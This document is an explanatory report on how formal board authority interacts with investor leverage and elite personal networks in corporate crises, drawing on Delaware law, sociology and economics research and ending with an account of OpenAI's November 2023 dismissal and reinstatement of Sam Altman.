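# Informal Elite Networks and Formal Authority in Technology Governance Crises

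## Boards, investors and personal networks: the background

A company's board of directors has the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and a government agency may have the legal right to refuse a licence or close a failing bank. Lawyers can usually say who holds such a right, but it is harder to predict whether the decision will last. Investors can threaten to withhold money, staff can threaten to leave, and people who have known one another for decades can use those ties to press for a reversal. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within a week.

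Company law and sociology are both relevant to these episodes. Company law describes formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, which can come from a statute, a charter, bylaws or the votes attached to shares. Sociologists have argued for seventy years about the personal ties among powerful people and how much those ties matter.

### What a board can do, and to whom it answers

Most large American companies register in Delaware, and Delaware law governs their internal affairs wherever they do business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. By default, more than half of the directors must attend a meeting, and more than half of those present must agree to a decision. On a board of five, then, three directors can hold a valid meeting and two of them can bind the company. A company's own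 rules can raise either requirement, and can lower the attendance needed to as little as a third of the directors. The board can also act without a meeting if every director signs a written consent.

The chief executive is an officer who works for the board. Even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot ordinarily fire the chief executive. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's note on a 2015 case, describes how the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers. The judge thought the bylaw would stop directors from doing one of their main jobs. Only the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, can give shareholders the power to remove officers.

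Shareholders elect the directors, and a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause. Directors cannot remove each other, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains, so a board that wants to remove a member can only outvote that person. When directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders normally need cause to remove one early. When the charter gives one class of shares its own seats, only that class can remove the directors in those seats without cause.

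The case of Allegro Development, a Texas company that sells software to energy traders, shows these rules in use. Eldon Klaassen founded it in 1984 and ran it. In 2007 and 2008 two investment funds put in $40 million in return for preferred shares, which carry special rights. The company then missed its targets, and its 2010 revenue was under $35 million against a forecast of $85 million. On November 1, 2012, near the end of a regular board meeting, the other four directors asked Klaassen to leave the room, confirmed their earlier decision to remove him, then called him back and voted him out as chief executive while he abstained. Justice Jacobs (2014), in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, recounts that they deliberately gave him no warning because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the bank accounts, the intellectual property and the staff. One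 of them, Raymond Hood, had emailed him a false reason for the company lawyer's presence. After the vote, Hood became interim chief executive.

Klaassen lost his job even though he owned most of the common stock. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board did not have to give him advance notice of its plans for a regular meeting. The deception could at most have made the dismissal voidable, and he had already gone along with the dismissal by negotiating for a consulting role and commenting on his successor's employment contract. His shares did give him a say in who sat on the board, but a founder in that position loses the job immediately and can retaliate only later, if at all. In June 2013 Klaassen tried to remove two of the directors who had voted against him, and the Court of Chancery upheld one of the removals.

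Directors of an ordinary company must serve the company and its stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026) write in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that Delaware directors must seek long-term value for the stockholders, and may look after workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When control of the company is changing hands, the duty narrows to getting the best price reasonably available. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 case.

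### Supervoting shares, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Several arrangements common among technology companies change this. One is supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. Founders usually hold these shares. Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds another 15 million shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 13% of the company but has 60% of the votes. The board can still dismiss the founder as chief executive. But unless the charter prevents it, the founder can then replace the board by written consent, and the new board can rehire the founder, all within days. Directors know this before they vote, which is presumably why such votes are rare.

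A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders. Delaware applies most of the same rules to nonprofits as to stock corporations, with "members" in place of stockholders, but many nonprofits have no separate members, and the sitting directors choose their own successors. When such a nonprofit controls a business, as OpenAI's did in 2023, nobody outside the board can vote to remove the directors. This puts the directors in a very strong position on paper, but it also leaves people with billions of dollars at stake without any ordinary way to object, so they will look for another. Anthropic, a rival AI company, combines features of both structures. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a special class of shares through which trustees without a financial stake elect some of the directors.

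A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on how this duty applies when control of such a company changes hands. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender whose independent directors had approved a rescue that gave control to two of its existing lenders. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the directors had not tested the market properly, but the court dismissed the claim. Directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put price above everything else, and the corporate law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) stresses that they are required, and not only allowed, to weigh the other interests.

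Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the company's mission against stockholders' financial interests, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less). Directors who were informed and disinterested are still protected unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. So a board that turns down money for the sake of its mission has a good defence in court. But nobody outside the company can make it turn the money down, and in the standard form the stockholders still elect the board.

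### Elite networks, from Mills to Mizruchi

None of these rules covers ties formed at school. An elite network is the set of personal and professional ties among investors, executives, directors and advisers who can call on one another directly. The modern idea comes mostly from *The Power Elite* (1956), by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. He argued that the leaders of the big corporations, the armed forces and the federal government had come to form overlapping circles. In his account, they came from similar families and colleges, met at the same clubs and resorts, and sat on the same boards. They also increasingly moved into one another's jobs, as when a general joined a company's board or an executive became Secretary of Defense.

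Mills also wrote that his argument did not rest primarily on personal friendship, a caution that people who use his idea tend to forget. People in similar posts with coinciding interests will often act alike without being friends, and friends can disagree about policy. Likewise, in a fight over a single company, two investors who have never met will push the same way if they hold the same shares, and secret ties would not explain their agreement. To show that a network mattered, one has to show that somebody did something their financial interests alone would not have led them to do, acted faster than they otherwise would have, or knew something they otherwise would not have known.

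Later sociologists looked for something they could count and chose the interlocking directorate, in which one person sits on the boards of two or more companies. In *The Social Organization of the American Business Elite*, Michael Useem (1979) studied the 797 largest American corporations of 1969. Of their 8,632 directors, nearly a fifth (1,572) sat on at least two of the boards. In a sample of 2,003 directors, those on several boards were substantially more likely than the rest to help govern charities, public agencies and business policy groups. In *Organizing Business*, the opening chapter of his book *The Inner Circle*, Useem (1984) described these people as a small leading group in the United States and Britain who spoke for business as a whole. He thought most executives cared about little beyond their own firm.

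That inner circle may no longer exist. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), Mark Mizruchi argued that American chief executives had given up their leading role in national affairs. An early draft, *Power without Efficacy* (2007), sets out his explanation. In his account, an active government, strong unions and the large banks kept business leaders moderate and fairly united after the Second World War. Business had beaten back government and the unions by the early 1980s, the banks then lost their central place, and a wave of takeovers led executives to focus on their own firm's short-term performance. Writing for an LSE blog about their 2016 paper *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, Johan Chu and Jerry Davis reported that 61 people sat on five or more major corporate boards in 2000, and that by 2012 only one person did. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s,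 investors' advisers had come to regard such directors as overstretched, and nobody replaced them when they retired.

The sociologist G. William Domhoff disputes the larger conclusion. Tom Mills and Domhoff (2023), in *The Policy-Planning Capacity of the American Corporate Community*, found that policy groups were well integrated into corporate networks in 2010–11, as they had been in 1935–36. Mizruchi maintains his view in *Fractured?*, a reply to another critic, Andrew Collins. Useem (2015) moved some way towards Mizruchi's view in *From Classwide Coherence to Company-Focused Management and Director Engagement*, which describes the ties weakening inside the United States while ties to business elites abroad grew stronger.

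Much of this dispute need not be settled to understand a crisis at one company, because it concerns whether big business can act together over years on taxes or health care. Reversing a board's decision takes perhaps a dozen people who share an interest and can reach one another, acting together for a few days. Fragmentation does not rule that out, and it does not seem to have harmed the rich. Mizruchi and Hyman (2014), in *Elite fragmentation and the decline of the United States*, observe that firms became better at winning favours from the government one at a time, and Mizruchi and Chu (2025), in *The power of fragmented elites*, point out that the disorganised elite of recent years has gained far more economically than the united one did. The counts also cover the boards of large public corporations and mostly leave out venture capital funds and private start-ups, where many technology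 crises happen. Chu and Davis considered whether private equity, charity boards or clubs had taken over the old role and saw no sign that any had yet. Whether a tight network surrounds a particular technology company therefore has to be established case by case.

### Formal authority, contractual leverage and informal influence

Accounts of corporate crises often say that "investors forced the board's hand". This could mean that the investors had the votes, had a contractual right, or had no formal power and relied on personal contact.

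A restaurant can illustrate three kinds of power. The owner has formal authority, such as the right to sack the chef. The landlord has contractual leverage, which is power that comes from an agreement, because the lease bars the owner from turning the place into a nightclub. The chef has informal influence, which comes from ties, reputation, information or the ability to leave rather than from a legal right or contract. She has no vote and no special clause in her contract, but the owner knows that the waiters and half the regulars would follow her to a new place across the street.

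Allegro's board had the formal authority to dismiss Klaassen. The funds had a contract under which, from late December 2012, they could require the company to buy back their shares, and much of the quarrel was about this right. Klaassen had a contractual right to block any sale the funds tried to force for less than $390 million, as long as he kept at least 11% of the stock. After his dismissal he tried informal influence, but it did not get him his job back. He wrote to ExxonMobil, a major client, that the company had become "dysfunctional", and he hosted events for employees at which he disparaged the new management.

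A lender's contractual power can also turn into voting power. MPower's loan agreements required it to keep a minimum amount of cash, and in early 2025 it was about to fall short. The lenders who offered to rescue it already held about 25% of the common stock, and the deal let them raise that to nearly 85%. Greco and Guarnera describe a careful process, with independent directors, outside advisers and a search for other offers, and nothing in their account suggests improper pressure. But the company's need for cash had narrowed the directors' options before they met.

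Informal influence is the hardest of these to observe, because when it is most effective, nothing visible happens. The best evidence may be statistical. In *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, Nguyen found that boards of major French firms were less likely to dismiss chief executives for poor performance if they belonged to the same social networks as some of the directors. The result held after controls for the executive's ability and for the possibility that well-connected boards knew more. Only 62% of the chief executives who were forced out found new employment, and the connected ones were more likely to find a job, and to find a better one. Leaders of major French firms tend to come from a few elite colleges where they form long friendships, as Cambridge Judge Business School (2012) explains, and Silicon Valley may work differently. Still, the finding suggests that a good deal of informal influence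 operates before any vote, by keeping dismissals from being proposed, whereas the public crises are cases in which the board went ahead.

### When a decision holds

A decision holds if, after the pressure has passed, it is still in force and the people who made it still hold office. The second condition matters because if the directors lose their seats, their successors can reverse the decision. Allegro's board met the first condition but only partly met the second, because Klaassen unseated one of the four directors who had voted him out.

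When a formal body acts against people with strong ties, whether its decision holds depends partly on its legal right to decide. Klaassen's defeat shows that this right can be enough even against a founder with most of the common stock. OpenAI's directors had the right too, and nobody outside the board could vote them out.

A board that gives way to rich and well-connected people has sometimes been wronged, but its reversal does not prove that its original decision was right. Boards make mistakes, and staff or investors who protest may know things about the company that the directors do not, so pressure can correct a bad decision as well as defeat a good one. A decision's survival does not show that it was wise either. The Delaware courts decided that Klaassen had lost his right to challenge his dismissal, and did not have to decide whether Allegro was better off without him.

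## Why the legal right to decide is not the same as control

Allegro's directors had the legal right to dismiss Eldon Klaassen, but they hid their plan from him because he had access to the company's bank accounts and staff. Most boards have a milder version of this problem. They depend on the people they supervise for information and for the work itself, so they can have the legal right to decide but little control. Economists have concentrated on boards' dependence on others for information, while sociologists have looked more at who could leave and who knows whom.

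### A model of who really decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority from real authority, which they define as effective control over decisions. They follow the German sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can run much of a bureaucracy without owning any of it. In their model, an agent works for a principal who holds formal authority. One of their examples is a company's managers and its board of directors.

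A principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike at first, and some would turn out very badly. Each can spend effort to learn more. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would bring, and the agent has probability e. Anyone whose effort fails learns nothing. The agent then makes a proposal, and the principal chooses.

If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project and can ignore the agent. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and she gains nothing if no project goes ahead. So the principal decides with probability E and the agent with probability (1 − E)e. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither has learned anything and they do nothing.

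If a part-time board has E = 0.2 and a full-time chief executive has e = 0.9, the board decides 20% of the time and the chief executive decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, nothing happens. The chief executive decides more than three times as often as the board, even though the board holds all the formal authority.

Whether this hurts the board depends on how far the two want the same things. Aghion and Tirole write B for the profit from the principal's favourite project, and α for the share of B that she can expect when the agent gets his favourite instead. Her expected payoff is

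E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her investigation.

If B is 100 and α is 0.9, the board can expect 20 + 64.8 = 84.8 before its costs. If α is 0.2, it can expect only 20 + 14.4 = 34.4. The chief executive makes 72% of the decisions in both cases, but the board loses little when the chief executive shares its aims.

Such a board also has little reason to check. When α is 0.9, raising E from 0.2 to 0.3 would gain it only 1.9, compared with 8.2 when α is 0.2. Both sides know α in the model, but a real board has to guess it. If the board trusts its chief executive too much, it will investigate too little to discover its mistake.

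More investigation by the principal discourages the agent. He gains from his own research only when she has not done hers, so if E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, his reward for finding a good project halves. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its boss has slightly more to supervise than she can handle, since her subordinates then know she will not overrule them too often. Such overload may suit a manufacturer choosing products, but it is less attractive when the board's main job is to stop something dangerous.

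The agent can also make the principal's research easier by telling her what he already knows. Let β be the share of his own best outcome that he can expect from her favourite project. In the model, he gets β if she learns enough to choose for herself, and otherwise gets his own favourite with probability e, so he gains from informing her only when β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, the chief executive will help the board learn only if its choice would give him more than 90% of what he wants. Even mild disagreement with the board therefore gives a very capable executive a reason to tell it little, and OpenAI's former directors later complained of being in roughly this position.

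Lack of time makes this worse. In another version of the model, the principal starts to investigate only after the agent makes his proposal, and every day of delay costs money. She checks less thoroughly when she has less time. Several principals may do no better than one, because if ten co-owners share the benefit of an investigation equally, each has only a tenth of the incentive to investigate. The exception is when one person's research quickly becomes very expensive, so that many part-time investigators learn more together. When the principals want different things, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

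A principal who knows little can still use her right to say no. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some projects would do her real harm, she can refuse every proposal until the agent proves that his project is not one of them. This works only when the agent can offer proof, as an engineer can by showing a board test results. A chief executive can hardly prove that he has been candid.

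### What happens after the decision

The basic model ends when the principal chooses, so nobody resigns afterwards, withholds money or calls a journalist. Aghion and Tirole deliberately left out quitting. They set the payoffs so that any project the principal picks leaves the agent at least as well off as no project. They add that quitting would naturally enter the model if the principal's choice could hurt the agent badly. Dismissing a chief executive is clearly such a choice.

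Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a case closer to a boardroom crisis, in which the agent may start a project without permission and stopping it later costs the principal an amount c. She steps in only when the gain is larger than c. Suppose that overruling the agent is worth 30 in a minor dispute and 80 in a serious one, and that c is 50. She will act only in the serious dispute. If c rises to 90, she will not act in either, although her legal rights have not changed. Aghion and Tirole treat c as fixed, but in a real dispute the executive's allies can raise it after the board has voted, and the directors may have voted expecting a much lower figure.

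The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A controls and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

The restaurant's chef has this kind of power. If the owner hires a second cook who is nearly as good, the chef loses much of it, even though her contract has not changed. At Allegro, the board could do without Klaassen because Raymond Hood could take over immediately.

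Emerson also described how the weaker side of an unequal relationship can respond. It can learn to want less, find another supplier, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to turn. A board that fears its chief executive can decide in advance how much disruption it would accept and line up a successor. Employees usually have to act together, because a company can replace one engineer who resigns but probably not five hundred who resign at once. Whether they do so depends on how many others each expects to join, as in threshold models of collective action.

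The two sides usually depend on each other. An investor who cuts off a company's money may destroy the value of his own shares, and employees who walk out may leave behind stock they haven't sold. A threat to do either is more believable when the person making it has a good alternative.

Emerson's account can become circular if researchers infer who was dependent solely from who lost. They can avoid this by looking for alternatives that existed before the outcome was known, such as a signed job offer, another source of computing power, or enough cash to last six months without the investor. Such alternatives are harder to document for informal ties, which leave fewer records.

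### Brokers and the rise of the Medici

An alternative is useful only to someone who can reach it, so it matters who stands between the people involved. In *Structural Holes* (1992), the American sociologist Ronald Burt called a gap between groups that have little contact a "structural hole". Someone with ties to both groups, known as a broker, hears news from each before the other does, can decide what to pass on, and can sometimes set the terms on which they deal.

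Suppose ten investors all know one another, and so do ten engineers, but only one outsider knows people in both groups. Introductions between any of the hundred possible pairs of investor and engineer have to go through her. If one engineer befriends one investor, the others can go through them instead. A broker therefore has some reason to keep her contacts apart.

*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993), the best-known study of brokerage, used historians' records to map nine kinds of tie among 92 elite Florentine families, including marriages, business partnerships, loans and patronage. The Medici had married into old families, mostly from other parts of the city, and did business with newer and less prestigious families nearer home. These two groups of supporters had little to do with each other except through the Medici. Their opponents, a group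 of old families around the Albizzi, were linked by many marriages but had no leader they would all follow.

In 1433 those opponents got the city's government to arrest and exile Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family. A new government friendlier to him took office a year later. When Rinaldo degli Albizzi called his allies to arms against it, several hesitated and the rising collapsed. The government brought Cosimo home, and he dominated Florence until his death in 1464, though he rarely held the highest offices, which had terms of only two months.

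Cosimo also revealed so little about his aims that Padgett and Ansell compare him to a sphinx. Each group could believe that he was on its side. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2003) notes in *Robust Action*, a short commentary on their paper, that ambiguity is very useful when people are scheming against one another and nobody knows how things will turn out. Scientia's *Professor John F. Padgett*, a profile of the study's first author, explains that Cosimo could tell some of his circles contradictory things with little risk of discovery because they overlapped only in him. A textbook chapter, *Betweenness Centrality*, describes something less calculated: the Medici often stayed out of the city's quarrels because they had interests on every side.

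Florence is one city, and people study the Medici because they won. Their great bank helped, but money alone does not explain the result, since Palla Strozzi was richer and ended up in exile. Cosimo de' Medici was still subject to formal authority despite his network. One government lawfully banished him, and he could return only because the next one lawfully recalled him. His contacts mattered because they could still act together when the people in office changed. Many chief executives are in a position a little like his. A chief executive may be the only person who talks every week to the directors, the main investors and the senior staff, and these groups may know one another mainly through the chief executive.

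### Friends on the board

Researchers have measured fairly well what happens when directors have ties to the chief executive they supervise. Stock exchange rules and most earlier research count directors as independent if they have no financial or family tie to the company or its chief executive. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009), a study of Fortune 100 companies, also considered social ties, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were also socially independent. The boards that met both standards paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to dismiss them for poor performance.

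Nguyen's *Does the Rolodex Matter?* measures how much elite ties protect chief executives from dismissal, using 2,536 half-yearly observations of the largest listed French firms between 1994 and 2001. For the same poor performance, a connected chief executive was almost three times less likely to lose the job, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *It’s not what you know, it’s who you know* (2012). Nguyen and Van Appelghem's *X, ENA... The power of the network, an obstacle to executive control* reports that two of the elite colleges behind these ties, the École Polytechnique and the École Nationale d'Administration, produced a third of the chief executives in the country's main share index.

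A chief executive can earn a director's loyalty without having known the director beforehand. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, counted directors as "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. In their data on the 1,500 companies in the main Standard & Poor's share indices from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors on the average board were independent in the usual sense, but 47% were co-opted, and only about a third were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive took office.

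A bad year raised a chief executive's risk of dismissal less when more of the board was co-opted. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option, from about five to about eight directors on a ten-person board, weakened the link between share returns and forced departure by almost two-thirds. The share of independent directors made no clear difference. Boards become more co-opted the longer a chief executive stays, so Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that time in office could predict. They still found the effect, though less firmly on one of their measures, so long service cannot explain all of it.

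Coles and colleagues used a rough measure of dismissal. They treated any departure before the age of 60 as forced, because companies often describe a sacking as a resignation, so their count includes people who left for a better job. Their finding concerns how closely departures follow poor returns, not how many chief executives leave. In the same estimates, co-opted boards lost more chief executives overall.

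The strongest evidence that co-opted directors cause the difference comes from a change in the rules. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American stock exchanges began to require boards with a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly had to appoint new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. A reform meant to strengthen boards thus made some of them more co-opted, for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. Coles and colleagues found broadly the same effects when they used this change as a test.

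Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, studied how firm value changes when a director with ties to the chief executive leaves the board. Their sample covered 2,083 large American firms between 2000 and 2007. They counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two had worked at another company together, attended the same school at the same time, or belonged to the same club or charity. They focused on directors who died or reached the retirement age, because such departures usually have little to do with the firm's performance. In 151 of these cases the departing independent director had a tie to the chief executive, and in 816 the director had none. Firm value, measured as the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts, rose about 7% more after the tied directors left.

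That is a large effect, but the estimate is uncertain and statistically significant only at the 10% level. The rise appeared mainly in firms where shareholders had weak rights, perhaps because strong shareholders can do some of the board's work. But when Fracassi and Tate tested the difference between the two groups of firms, it was not statistically significant. Independent directors as a whole do seem valuable. In a summary of his research, Nguyen (2015) reports that share prices fell by 0.85% on average when an independent director died suddenly.

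Researchers agree less about what friendly boards let chief executives do. Fracassi and Tate found that firms with more ties bought other companies more often, and that their bids lost shareholders $473 million on average, against about $119 million for other firms. Nguyen, Quoc-Anh Do and Yen Teik Lee studied a similar period and found that connected firms made fewer acquisitions. Both studies found that investors reacted worse to connected firms' deals.

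Newer work has mostly extended these results. *Protecting Your Friends* found that division managers with a school, work or social tie to the chief executive were about 40% less likely to leave in what looked like a forced exit, and that their division's results made no clear difference to whether they stayed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-opted directors to company rules that protect managers against takeovers. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2024) reviews a literature that has grown quickly since Coles and colleagues published their measure.

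Ties to people at other companies can restrain a director too. *Keeping Directors In Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) combined a large survey of directors with interviews. When directors backed changes that gave their board more control over management, directors at other companies became cooler towards them, inviting them to fewer informal meetings and asking for their opinion less often. Directors treated this way were less likely to back such changes again, even though nobody had threatened them or broken a rule.

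The same circles can also spread stricter control over chief executives. *Defections from the Inner Circle*, Westphal and Zajac's earlier study of major American companies over ten years, proposed that chief executives who sit on other boards normally protect their fellow chief executives, but may push for stricter control once their own board has imposed it on them. The social penalty may also be weaker today than it was in 2003. Chu and Davis (2016) found that the inner circle had disappeared, so a director who offends people at one company is less likely to meet them at the next.

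### When friendly boards do better

Aghion and Tirole's condition for sharing information suggests a case for friendly boards. If the chief executive tells the board more when β is high, a board he trusts will learn things that a hostile one will not. The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira developed this idea in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the directors information they can use to overrule him. He may therefore withhold information from a tough board, which can leave shareholders worse off than they would be with a more lenient one.

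This argument is strongest when the board's main job is to advise. It is much weaker when the board must decide whether to remove the chief executive, because friendly directors may be well informed and still not want to act. Nguyen thought both effects were present in the French firms he studied, but that leniency outweighed the benefit of better information, since he found no sign that connected firms performed better.

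A board might avoid the problem by having other sources inside the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) considers directors who know some of the other senior managers and so could ask sharper questions and learn how capable the chief executive is. But a chief executive who anticipates this can recruit directors who are friends of loyal managers, and then the board learns only what those managers want it to know.

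Some of the other favourable evidence concerns ties between boards. In *Boardroom Centrality and Firm Performance* (2013), David Larcker, Eric So and Charles Wang measured how well a board's members were connected to the boards of other companies. Shares in the firms with the best-connected boards outperformed those with the least connected by an average of 4.68% a year, after adjusting for risk. Well-connected directors may hear early about suppliers, customers or new practices. This is compatible with Fracassi and Tate's findings, since a director can know many people at other companies without an earlier tie to the chief executive.

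Ties among directors may also help them stand up to management. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) found less excess pay and less earnings manipulation where members of the same board committee were connected to one another. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links even such boards to more innovation, arguing that managers take more risks on new ideas when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failure.

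Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2009), in *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, found that each extra connection outside the firm added about $17,000 to a chief executive's pay, at both well-governed and badly governed companies. They concluded that companies were paying for something useful, so high pay for well-connected executives is not in itself a sign of favouritism. But contacts that help the company in a normal year also give the executive people to call on in a fight with the board.

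### From ordinary years to crises

Forced departures are rare, at about 2.5% a year in the data that Coles and colleagues used, so even a large relative effect on them can be small in absolute terms. Suppose that 6% of unconnected chief executives and 2% of connected ones lose their jobs after a bad year, in line with Nguyen's ratio. Of 100 connected executives who have a bad year, 98 keep their jobs, but 94 would have done so without their connections, and only four keep them because of those connections. A well-connected chief executive's survival is therefore very weak evidence that the connections were the reason.

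These studies also record whether a chief executive left, but not whether the board then reinstated them, and the crises in this report begin with the dismissal. After directors vote to dismiss a chief executive, the outcome depends on whether that person can call on investors, business partners and staff, which none of the studies measured. The studies also cover large listed companies, which have a daily share price and voting shareholders. The results may differ in either direction for a private start-up or a company controlled by a nonprofit.

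Some of the mechanisms probably do carry over. A director who expects her peers to treat her coldly for backing a reform can expect worse for sacking a celebrated founder. Renneboog and Zhao (2018), in *Director Networks, Turnover, and Appointments*, found that well-networked directors learn of other openings and leave their firms more easily. In Emerson's terms, such a director depends less on the company, which could give her the confidence to hold firm. It could equally make resigning her easiest option, in which case her replacement would get her vote.

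The averages are most useful before a crisis, when anyone can count how many directors joined under the present chief executive and how many already knew him. Researchers cannot tell from them whether a particular phone call changed a director's mind over a weekend. That requires messages, minutes and sworn testimony, which companies seldom release unless someone sues.

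## The OpenAI crisis of November 2023: what happened and how it is known

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. His lawsuit against OpenAI brought out sworn testimony and private messages about Altman's dismissal. Until then, outsiders had mostly press reports based on unnamed sources and the participants' public statements. The order of events is now fairly clear, but the reasons for the dismissal are still disputed.

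### A board that answered to nobody

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business to pay for its research. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled both. The nonprofit owned a management company, which ran OpenAI Global, a "capped-profit" company that limited investors' earnings. Microsoft had a minority stake in OpenAI Global, and employees and other investors held theirs through a separate holding company.

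Microsoft and the other investors had no board seats and no vote on who held them. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that this was deliberate, because investors might prefer a quick profit to OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. The investors still had contractual leverage and informal influence. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on.

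Unlike Delaware's usual rules, OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting. The majority did not have to give notice or show cause, and could remove even the chair, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*.

Three directors left during 2023: the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Three of the six who remained were company executives, namely Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was an entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a research centre on technology and security. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive on a board of six, as the BBC's *How OpenAI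 created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted, but would not have been enough on the earlier board of nine.

Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Nguyen's French data could show only that friendly boards protect chief executives on average. Sutskever's testimony describes a specific case, in which a director held back from proposing a dismissal because he expected to lose the vote.

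### From dismissal to return

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, without telling him about the meeting. Altman had at most ten minutes' warning. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers also left.

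By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. According to press reports, they agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The board instead replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. At least two other people had reportedly turned down an executive job.

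The pressure was greatest on Monday, November 20. Microsoft announced jobs for Altman and Brockman, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been planning a tender offer that would let employees sell their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, but the sale was now in doubt. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

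The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, November 22. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and, as chair, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when three more directors also joined (Fortune, 2024). By then, an outside law firm had concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

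The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days, and only one of the four directors who made it kept his seat. Altman got his job back without any shareholder votes. Klaassen had such votes at Allegro, but they did not save his job.

### The talks with Anthropic

That weekend, the board also talked to Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders had founded, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. In Emerson's terms, the directors were looking for an alternative that would make them less dependent on Altman. They badly needed one by then, but it would have helped them much more before the vote.

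The main account comes from Sutskever's deposition, a sworn interview by lawyers in Musk's case on October 1, 2025. He recalled that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, on either Saturday or Sunday. A second call followed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended quickly. He said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors had been "a lot more supportive", and Toner had been the most supportive.

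Toner publicly denied this in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. She wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. The two mainly disagree about what the other directors wanted, and their accounts of who arranged the call may be similar. The article says Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he actually said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

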